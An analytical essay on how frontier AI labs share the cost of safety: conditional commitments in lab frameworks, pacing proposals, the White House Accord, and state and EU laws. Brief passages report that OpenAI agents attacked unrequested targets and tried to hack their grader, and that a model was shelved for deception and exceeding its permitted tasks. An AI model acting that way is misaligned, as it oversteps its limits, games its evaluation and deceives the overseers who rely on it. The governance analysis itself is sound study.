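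In August 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the promise as at least 20 percent of computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company". That category is much wider than aligning superintelligence and could include work that OpenAI needs to sell its products, such as filters against misuse. Altman gave no figures for what the company had used so far. The four years run until July 2027, so one can't strictly call the original promise broken, but the public evidence suggests that the team it was made for did not get the compute.

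No rival had promised OpenAI anything in return, and nobody outside the company could measure whether it was setting aside the chips it had promised. A company in that position has a strong incentive to delay doing so when a product team wants the same chips.

### Safeguards that depend on a rival

Some companies have written the problem of rivals into their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, covers dangerous capabilities at two levels, High and Critical, in areas such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI promises particular safeguards at each level. But if a rival develops or releases a system at one of these levels without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it then accepts three conditions:

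- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge it.
- OpenAI's safeguards must remain "more protective than the other AI developer", and it must share information to support that claim.

The key sentence in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced that version, is "we may adjust our requirements." Fortune (2025) reported that critics focused on this line. They paid less attention to a provision about how OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether the safeguards for any new model are sufficient. Among other things, the group considers the "baseline risk" from rivals' models already in use. Rivals' carelessness could therefore affect an ordinary release decision even if OpenAI never formally lowered its requirements, and the duty to acknowledge a change publicly might not apply.

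The framework stayed in use well into 2026. In May, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties, called it "the foundation" of OpenAI's approach to severe risks. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied it to a new model, the first OpenAI had placed at the Critical level. By then, OpenAI had said it would revise the framework.

Google DeepMind makes a more general reservation. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework says that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole field adopts them. It presents these safeguards as recommendations to the industry, and Google's own adoption may depend on whether others take similar steps. Unlike OpenAI, Google does not promise to keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's. Under Meta's framework of the same month, a model reaches the most serious risk level only if it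 would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a danger that a rival's model already poses might not count.

### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic had gone furthest in promising to act alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause if it could not implement adequate safeguards before its models reached the next level of danger. The company could loosen this commitment only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing toward catastrophe. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

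In October 2024, Anthropic added a footnote that widened the exception to its promise. If another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards on the grounds that its contribution to the risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that any developer of AI able to automate AI research make a strong argument that even malicious insiders could not use that AI to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

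Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and to influence the others. It adds that this has not happened yet, so it changed its promise in anticipation. Anthropic also overlooks the footnote when it describes the previous policy as applying regardless of what other developers did.

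Some of Anthropic's promises remain unconditional. It has promised to maintain at least its present protections against people who want help making known chemical or biological weapons, and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, though it calls these "not hard commitments".

The promises to delay depend on other companies. They concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or that double the pace of AI progress. An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

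- If it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument about their own, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.
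- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic's promise for when it leads resembles the start of Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, in which the lab in front waits at the safety line. In their model, though, the labs keep to a safe pace once the others catch up. Anthropic promises to do so only if every relevant rival is demonstrably careful. If it has two careful rivals and one careless one, all close behind, neither promise to delay applies. The same is true if Anthropic can't tell how careful its rivals are, which it expects in many cases.

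When Anthropic relies on rivals' conduct to justify going ahead despite a high industry-wide risk, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If this argument is a major factor in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect its public mission, must approve the risk report. These requirements make the decision more visible, but the approval still comes from inside Anthropic.

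Anthropic remains free to do more than it has promised, and in April 2026 it added a clarification that it can pause whenever it thinks it should. But a rival or a regulator can't rely on that freedom as they could on a promise. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company abandoned a commitment not to move ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the new version, thinks the earlier approach of making specific commitments was a mistake.

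In Seoul, Anthropic promised not to develop a model whose risk it could not keep below its thresholds. The new policy seems hard to reconcile with that promise if Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations count as those thresholds, but otherwise there may be no conflict. Each signatory defines its own thresholds, so Anthropic can change the limit it promised not to exceed.

### Three labs that spend 8, 6 and 2

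A careful lab has reason to object to paying for safety alone. Suppose three labs, each deciding independently, would spend 8, 6 and 2 on safety. All three benefit from the total of 16, but the first pays four times as much as the third and may lose customers and investors to it. If each lab instead matches the lowest spender, they all pay the same, but the total falls to 6 and the third lab's existing level of 2 becomes the industry standard.

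The first two labs could instead promise to keep their present spending and add one unit for every unit the third adds. The table compares the three rules, with the total after each set of figures.

| Rule | Third lab stays at 2 | Third lab rises to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Labs ignore each other | 8, 6, 2 (16) | 8, 6, 4 (18) |
| All match the lowest | 2, 2, 2 (6) | 4, 4, 4 (12) |
| Others keep their level and add what the third adds | 8, 6, 2 (16) | 10, 8, 4 (22) |

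Under either conditional rule, when the third lab spends 2 more units, the total rises by 6. The lab gains if a unit of safety is worth more to it than a third of the unit's cost, whereas without the promises the unit would need to be worth the full cost. A threat to match the lowest spender could therefore, in principle, lead a careless lab to spend more rather than start a race to the bottom, if that lab cares enough about safety and believes the others will follow.

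If the other lab doesn't respond, a promise to add keeps the total at 16 but leaves the first lab with a burden of 8 against 2. A promise to match relieves the first lab, but everyone loses 10 units of safety.

OpenAI's clause is a limited form of matching. A lab that used it could go from 8 to slightly above 2, provided this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. How strict that condition is depends on the danger. Someone who wants help with a weapon can go to whichever lab has the weakest filters, so strong filters elsewhere may achieve little, as in Polborn's model, where only the least restricted technology matters. But if the danger is that each lab might lose control of its own AI systems, the first lab's precautions reduce the risk whatever the third lab does, and lowering them would almost certainly increase it. OpenAI's clause covers both weapons and AI that improves itself,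 and the argument for it is much weaker for self-improving AI.

Even with misuse, several labs could each pass OpenAI's test and still do damage together. Once the first lab has loosened its filters because of the third, the second can point to two loosely guarded rivals, so it has a stronger case for loosening than the first lab had.

Anthropic's current policy is closer to the promise to add protections, since it keeps some whatever its rivals do and offers more if they are careful. But the old promise to stop would have required more of Anthropic in the worst cases, so the company has also lowered the level of protection it guarantees. Whether that makes the world safer depends on whether a company that pauses alone loses too much influence. In Gan's model, one lab's near-halt did lower the risk, but the model leaves out any safety research the lab would have shared with its rivals had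 it stayed at the frontier. Anthropic says it wants to protect that benefit, though nobody has measured how large it is.

### Promises to do more

Amodei argues that competition also spreads safety practices, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. He bases this on his own experience and offers no data. Recruitment gives a lab a private return on its safety work, so it probably helps most with practices that are visible and fairly easy to adopt. A rival seems less likely to give up months of its lead because a few engineers went elsewhere.

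Amodei also concedes that the effect is stronger for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Anthropic has agreed to admit outside evaluators, a step the White House Accord of September 2026 also encouraged. This may be a better test of the idea, because other companies' responses will be visible.

The most generous conditional promise is in OpenAI's charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and assist it. The typical trigger is a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. Any company that kept this promise would give up its whole lead rather than just slow down. But as Felstead points out, the charter doesn't define such a project or explain how to tell that it is close, so OpenAI could always find that the condition had not been met.

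Felstead also notes a legal obstacle. If OpenAI stopped competing, this might count as its own decision, but negotiating with a competitor over the terms of OpenAI's assistance might count as an illegal agreement to restrict output. A joint pause carries a similar risk under American antitrust law. This may be one reason labs publish separate policies that react to each other instead of signing a contract, although none of the companies gives that explanation. Labs can rewrite their own published policies, so these policies give rivals far less reason to go first than a contract that stated exactly what each lab had to do.

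Acting together would also make some safeguards cheaper. Anthropic recommends security strong enough to stop the most capable attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime, so labs within such a regime would no longer have to guard their model weights against one another. A lab that acts alone bears the cost by itself, and it may also pay more for the same protection because it has to guard against everyone.

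### Costs the companies have reported

OpenAI gave an unusually specific account of its costs in August 2026. It had recently had a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and suspected that its next model was dangerously good at cyberattacks. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. New monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much compute as the model activity it monitored. (This is a fifth of a different quantity from the one OpenAI promised in 2023.)

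OpenAI accepted these costs without waiting for its rivals, and it tightened its safeguards instead of using its competitor clause. But a model that breaks out of OpenAI's own systems harms OpenAI first, so fear of another incident could explain the pause even if the company was unwilling to bear costs for the industry's safety. OpenAI mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total in dollars or chips, so we can't tell whether its costs were higher or lower than Google's or Anthropic's.

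## The 2026 proposals to slow AI development

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the frontier companies asked the US government for a way for the companies to slow down together. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, requests support for an international effort to build the tools needed to pace "automated AI development", in which AI systems do much of the research on their own successors. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

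The statement doesn't propose a limit, specify a speed or name any companies, and its signatories ask only the government to spend anything. People who disagreed about how to divide the cost could therefore still sign it. But a joint limit on speed requires a way to measure speed, and the signatories write that the world lacks the tools. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing these tools voluntarily, before the government got involved.

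### What Anthropic offered without conditions

Amodei published a three-step plan on September 12. In 2023 he had seen little sense in a pause, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them in the extra months. Two things had changed his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

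His plan has these steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, access like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

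Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators immediately, whatever other developers did, and called on governments to require its rivals to do the same. It did not commit to slowing down on its own, and proposed that any limit on the rate of progress come from coordination. Amodei added that pacing would not mean halting training.

A company that lets in evaluators gives up some staff time and secrecy and risks an embarrassing report, but it needn't lose any of its lead. That is probably why Anthropic could make the offer alone. The offer still matters for burden sharing, because rivals who agreed to slow down would want someone inside each lab to tell them whether that lab had slowed down.

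The heads of rival companies quickly supported the plan. Two days later, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, had all responded favorably.

The companies gave up nothing by offering their support. As in the three-lab example at the start, every lab has reason to endorse a common slowdown even if it does not intend to slow down first. The endorsements are evidence that these companies would accept a limit on everyone, but not of what share of the burden each would accept. A lab that is behind might have in mind a limit that holds back the leader, while the leader might have in mind one that keeps every lab in its current position.

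### When rivals talk about slowing down

Six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

American antitrust law treats an agreement between competitors to cut output much like price-fixing, and good intentions are usually no defense. The subscribers' complaint also makes economic sense, since customers would bear part of the cost of a slowdown.

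But the subscribers have to prove there was an agreement. Companies that reach the same decision separately, or follow a rival's public example, generally haven't made one. Competitors may also jointly lobby for a law that restricts competition. The Supreme Court protected that right in *Noerr*, a 1961 case in which truckers had sued railroads over a lobbying campaign. Public statements in favor of pacing therefore look much easier to defend than a contract in which four labs promised to train more slowly.

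Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. They may have had different work in mind. Labs can share a test for deceptive behavior without restricting what either can sell, but agreeing on a date for their next training run might be such a restriction. Amodei acknowledged in September that some coordination that would help with pacing is "legally challenging" and needs government support.

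The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. With guidance, companies would know which talks the enforcement agencies were likely to leave alone. But private plaintiffs such as the subscribers could still sue, so a cautious company lawyer might still advise against any talks about the speed of development. An exemption would offer more protection, but it could also protect talks about prices or customers that someone had labeled as safety discussions.

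A statute that set the limit would avoid most of this difficulty, because each company would be obeying the government and would not need an agreement with its rivals.

### A model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI applied its own standards when it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 28, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of those standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it had permission to do.

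OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, roughly two to six weeks after the planned date for GPT-6.1. That interval is a poor measure of the delay, because OpenAI may have been preparing the later model anyway. There is also no good basis for estimating how much the decision cost in sales. A company that shelves a model loses whatever the model would have earned, but it also avoids the cost of any incident the model would have caused, and OpenAI had already had an incident.

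Shelving a release is also different from slowing research. It delays revenue, but the company can keep learning from the model and may even use it to develop a successor. The company could lose a quarter's sales and still keep most of its technical lead, which is what the proposals to pace development are mostly about.

### The Accord of September 29

On September 29, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The signers were the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The document runs to two pages, including one of signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company is to have:

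- controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking other systems in unintended ways
- an internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an outside auditor or evaluator to assess them independently
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and oversee the repairs.

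webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the principle behind the list, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". There is no joint limit, and one company's use of risk takes no room from another. The burden is whatever each has to spend to put the four layers in place.

All six companies have the same duties under the Accord, but some need to do more work to meet them. Anthropic had already promised to give evaluators more access than an ordinary audit would, and it had a board that approved some of its risk reports. Companies with weaker oversight have to build more from scratch, so the Accord puts the largest burden on those that had done the least. This is a reasonable way to divide the burden, and the reverse of what happens when labs act alone. The Accord places no duties on other companies,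 including Amazon and Microsoft, which joined the White House commitments of 2023 but did not sign the Accord.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump then created a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The FTC enforces antitrust law, so its chairman's involvement may reassure companies that are nervous about meeting, but it can't protect them from a private lawsuit.

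Reactions depended largely on what people thought of self-regulation. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the Accord in many ways a positive step toward a self-regulatory standard, though other questions about governing frontier AI remain open. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

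On December 3, the task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. These deadlines cover four central goals of the Accord, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Each company must form its internal safety team and hire an external auditor by December 31. Standards for the controls and reviews by the boards follow in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Faisal notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026) that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline.

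These dates are in an awkward order, because the companies will choose their auditors before agreeing on the minimum the auditors should find. Each company also hires its own auditor, so a company that wanted to leave the cost to others could look for a lenient one, much as a NATO member can report spending of 2.00 percent. Public embarrassment might deter it, and so might the Accord's suggestion that the measures could later become law.

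### Why audits leave the race as it was

The Accord sets no limit on how fast anyone develops AI. Gan applies the race model to it and finds that the Accord would not slow the labs, because each would still gain as much from speeding up. Audits could lead labs to do more safety work, but in that model, without a common rule that limits speed, five times as much safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75 percent to 54 percent.

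Real audits might slow a lab in a way that Gan's model leaves out. The labs in the model choose one research share and keep it, so an audit can't delay them by finding a fault that takes, say, six weeks to repair. The signers of the Accord promised to fix what their auditors found, and OpenAI's tests had just kept a model off the market. But these delays fall on whichever company finds a problem. They also give every company a reason not to look too hard for problems, unless its auditor is strict and its rivals' auditors are just as strict.

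### What Amodei asked of Congress

Amodei went further on November 30, outlining a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI without people in control), and pacing the frontier. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

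At the same time, Anthropic announced voluntary steps, including the six-week delay and 14-day wait described at the start. These can be compared with what it wants the law to require.

| | What Anthropic does alone | What it wants for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Embedded evaluators | Embedded evaluators, risk assessments, tests and audits |
| Using a new model in research | 14-day wait | Wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days |
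| Training | Delay of at least six weeks for the next generation | Government power to block risky training |

Anthropic unilaterally accepts much of the scrutiny it asks of others. Its own 14-day wait before using new models in research, however, is only 16 to 23 percent as long as the wait it proposes for all developers. The comparison is rough, because the 14-day wait applies to any model that advances the frontier, while the longer one applies only to a much stronger model. Still, it gives some idea of how much more a company will accept when it knows its rivals must accept it too.

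### Who would pay for a 60-to-90-day wait

A wait of 90 days doesn't set a lab back by 90 days. Its researchers can go on using the previous model in the meantime, so what they lose is the extra speed that the new one would have given them. Suppose research goes s times as fast with the new model as with the old one. In a wait of w days, the lab does work that would have taken w/s days with the new model, so its loss is

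w × (1 − 1/s).

| Speed of research with the new model | Loss from a 60-day wait | Loss from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 48 days | 72 days |
| 10 times | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule therefore burdens a lab most when its models are very good at AI research, and hardly at all when they are little help. If runaway self-improvement is the danger, each lab's burden is roughly proportional to how much it adds to that danger. An equal percentage cut in everyone's computing power would not distribute the burden this way.

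Whether a lagging lab gains depends on the baseline that a new model must greatly exceed. Suppose one lab is 90 days ahead of another, each lab's new model doubles the speed of its research, and the wait is also 90 days.

If the law compares each model with the same lab's previous one, both labs lose 45 days per generation and the leader stays 90 days ahead. If the law compares each model with the best model from any lab, only the leader has to wait. The follower reaches the same level 90 days later and can use its model at once, because the leader's is already as good. The lead shrinks to 45 days after one generation and disappears after two. From then on, whichever lab pulls ahead has to wait, much as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy.

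The version that compares labs with the frontier restrains the labs creating the new danger, which should suit a lab that is behind. But it would also make every lab prefer that another reach each new level first. Comparing a lab with its own past treats rivals more evenly, though it could delay a lab that was only catching up, long after others had used equally strong models without trouble.

Either version would need a rule about customers. If the leader sold access to its new model during the wait, its rivals could use that model in their own research while the leader's staff could not. The ban would have to cover every frontier developer's use of the model or keep the model off the market, which would also cost the leader revenue. A lab might also avoid the wait by training two moderately stronger models instead of one much stronger one.

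The stakes in a single generation of models are not enormous. By the formula in Gan's race model, a lab's chance of winning the prize would drop from 33 percent to 31 percent if it fell 45 days behind two equal rivals. But a lab that waited alone would lose 2 or 3 points with each model, and generations now follow each other quickly.

### Whether the limits protect the leaders

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the November outline was poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), a term for an industry, or one company in it, bending regulation to its own advantage.

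*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had raised a related objection in September from a very different perspective. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom and wants regulation to change those incentives. But Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and Karpf doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

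A leader can gain from certain limits. If every lab slows by the same amount, the leader keeps its lead with less effort, and a rival that had hoped to overtake it loses the chance. Anthropic could also gain from requirements it already meets. It has evaluators on its premises and publishes risk reports, so a law requiring both would raise its rivals' costs more than its own.

That last fact fits an innocent explanation equally well. Any company that has been taking safety measures alone would like its rivals to take them too, and a law requiring that would look just like this one. A better test of Amodei's intentions is whether he would accept terms that restrict Anthropic more than its rivals. A waiting period would do that if it applied only to frontier models, for as long as Anthropic led, but not if it were measured against each lab's own last model. The charge of capture may therefore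 depend on how the law defines the waiting period.

Fixed costs are a more serious worry for companies that don't yet compete at the frontier. Suppose evaluators, audits and risk assessments cost $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a startup with $50 million would spend 40%. Exempting small companies would remove most of that burden, and it would be safe as long as only large companies could afford to train the most dangerous models.

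## Laws that decide which developers must pay

California, New York and Illinois have passed AI safety laws that exempt smaller companies from most of their duties. The European Union's AI Act relies much less on a company's size. All four laws turn some of the companies' voluntary promises into legal duties, and their thresholds determine which companies must carry them out.

### Four laws and their thresholds

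The three state laws use the same two thresholds. A company is a frontier developer if it trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

*California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, requires every frontier developer to publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report to the state, normally every three months, on the risks of models they use internally.

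The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of this but gives companies 72 hours, instead of 15 days, to report an incident. It also exempts academic research at the state's universities. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, was the first American law to require outside audits of large developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

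The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, have no revenue threshold. Every provider must document its model and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A small company that trained one such model would have all these duties, although the Act calls for simpler ways for small companies to comply.

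| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
| Full duties apply to | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Models with systemic risk |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
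| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with $50 billion in revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, so the state fines alone would hardly deter it. Bad publicity and the prospect of a stricter law probably matter more. The EU could fine the same company up to $1.5 billion. For a company with €50 million in revenue, the EU maximum is €15 million, or 30 percent of revenue, though the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

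The state fines for failing to publish documents or report incidents apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that concealed an incident would break the law but face no fine under it.

All three states can also fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. A company can no longer promise strict safeguards and quietly drop them, but it can lower its risk of a fine by promising less. The most careful companies may therefore take on the largest legal risk.

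### Signing or refusing the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice, which 13 independent experts drew up, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's rules for general-purpose models. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so many companies could sign the Code without taking on its most expensive duties.

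Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. Anthropic also signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so the European Commission expects it to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was on the first list. Meta refused to sign any of it. TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* quotes Meta's Joel Kaplan as saying that the Code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

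Meta faces no penalty for refusing to sign, but it still has to obey the Act. It loses the legal certainty that signatories get, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and must show the Commission by its own means that it complies. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The value of these advantages won't be clear until the Commission rules on a company that didn't sign.

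If Kaplan is right that the Code goes beyond the Act, signatories do more than the law requires in return for certainty. But Meta's refusal to sign doesn't increase their burden, because Meta has the same legal duties as before. By contrast, a country that leaves a climate treaty escapes its duties and leaves more of the work to the others.

Signing the Code hasn't kept companies from being investigated. On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the whole Code, were among the first companies it questioned over safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as early as that month.

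### What a revenue threshold spares and what it misses

Suppose the yearly audit that Illinois requires costs $5 million for a company of any size. That is 0.01 percent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, 1 percent for one with $500 million and 10 percent for one with $50 million. The revenue threshold spares small companies this burden, but it leaves their models unaudited no matter how dangerous those models are.

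California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but they also wrote that these companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that this could require another law. From 2027, a state agency will recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

Revenue is a poor guide to what an AI company can afford, because investors may give a lab billions of dollars before it sells anything. A training run of 10²⁶ operations costs very roughly $100 million at recent chip rental prices, so a $5 million audit would add about 5 percent to that cost. The argument for sparing small companies is much stronger for those below the computing threshold. But a computing threshold also has a weakness, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations.

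No official estimate of what a frontier developer spends to comply with any of these laws seems to be public. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. But that estimate was for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, and predates the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Latham & Watkins expects developers that already comply with the California and New York laws to need only "modest adjustments" to comply with most of the Illinois law, with no significant new spending for more than a year, but gives no dollar figure.

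The audits may be expensive at first because so few firms can do them. Latham & Watkins point out that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence. An earlier draft of SB 53 would not have required audits until 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law dropped the audit requirement. New York's legislators also removed one, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

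New York and Illinois explicitly divide one cost among large developers, the state's cost of administering the law. Each developer must pay a "pro rata" share, but neither law specifies what the shares should be proportional to. Suppose administration costs $10 million a year and there are five large developers, four with $50 billion each in revenue and one with just over $500 million. The smallest would pay $2 million if the shares were equal, but about $25,000 if they were proportional to revenue.

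*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives two reasons why AI companies do too little safety research: much of its cost is fixed and upfront, and other companies benefit from the results. An exemption relieves a small company of a fixed cost but also lets it keep relying on research that others pay for.

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, would require developers to insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through a specialized insurer they jointly own. A careless company could then pay more than a careful one of the same size. This seems fairer than a revenue threshold, but the insurer would need a way to estimate each company's risk, which regulators lack.

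### When a weak rule makes products less safe

Many AI products come from companies that adapt someone else's model, for example to answer medical questions. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study what happens when a regulator sets a minimum safety level for the original provider, the adapting firm or both.

Once the regulator has announced the rule, the two companies agree on how to split their revenue. The provider then chooses a safety level b for its general-purpose model. The adapting firm raises this to a final level s, or leaves the market, in which case neither company earns anything. In the simplest version, revenue equals s, the provider's safety work costs b² and the adapting firm's costs (s − b)². With an equal split of revenue, their profits are

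s/2 − b² for the provider and s/2 − (s − b)² for the adapting firm.

Without a rule, the provider raises safety to 0.25 and stops, because going further would cost it more than it would earn. The adapting firm adds another 0.25 for the same reason, so the product's safety level reaches 0.5.

Now suppose the regulator requires a level of at least 0.4 from the adapting firm alone. The product is already safer than that, but the rule lets the provider stop its safety work, because the adapting firm must reach 0.4 by itself. The provider loses 0.05 in revenue because the product is less safe, but saves 0.0625 in costs. The adapting firm's costs rise from 0.0625 to 0.16, but it stays in the market because it still makes a small profit. The product ends up at 0.4, less safe than without the rule.

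Every row in the table uses an equal split of revenue. Laufer and colleagues work out the case with no rule and the case with both minimums, and the other rows follow from their formulas.

| Minimum required | Provider's level | Final level | Provider's profit | Adapting firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Adapting firm 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Adapting firm 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
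| Adapting firm 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Provider 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
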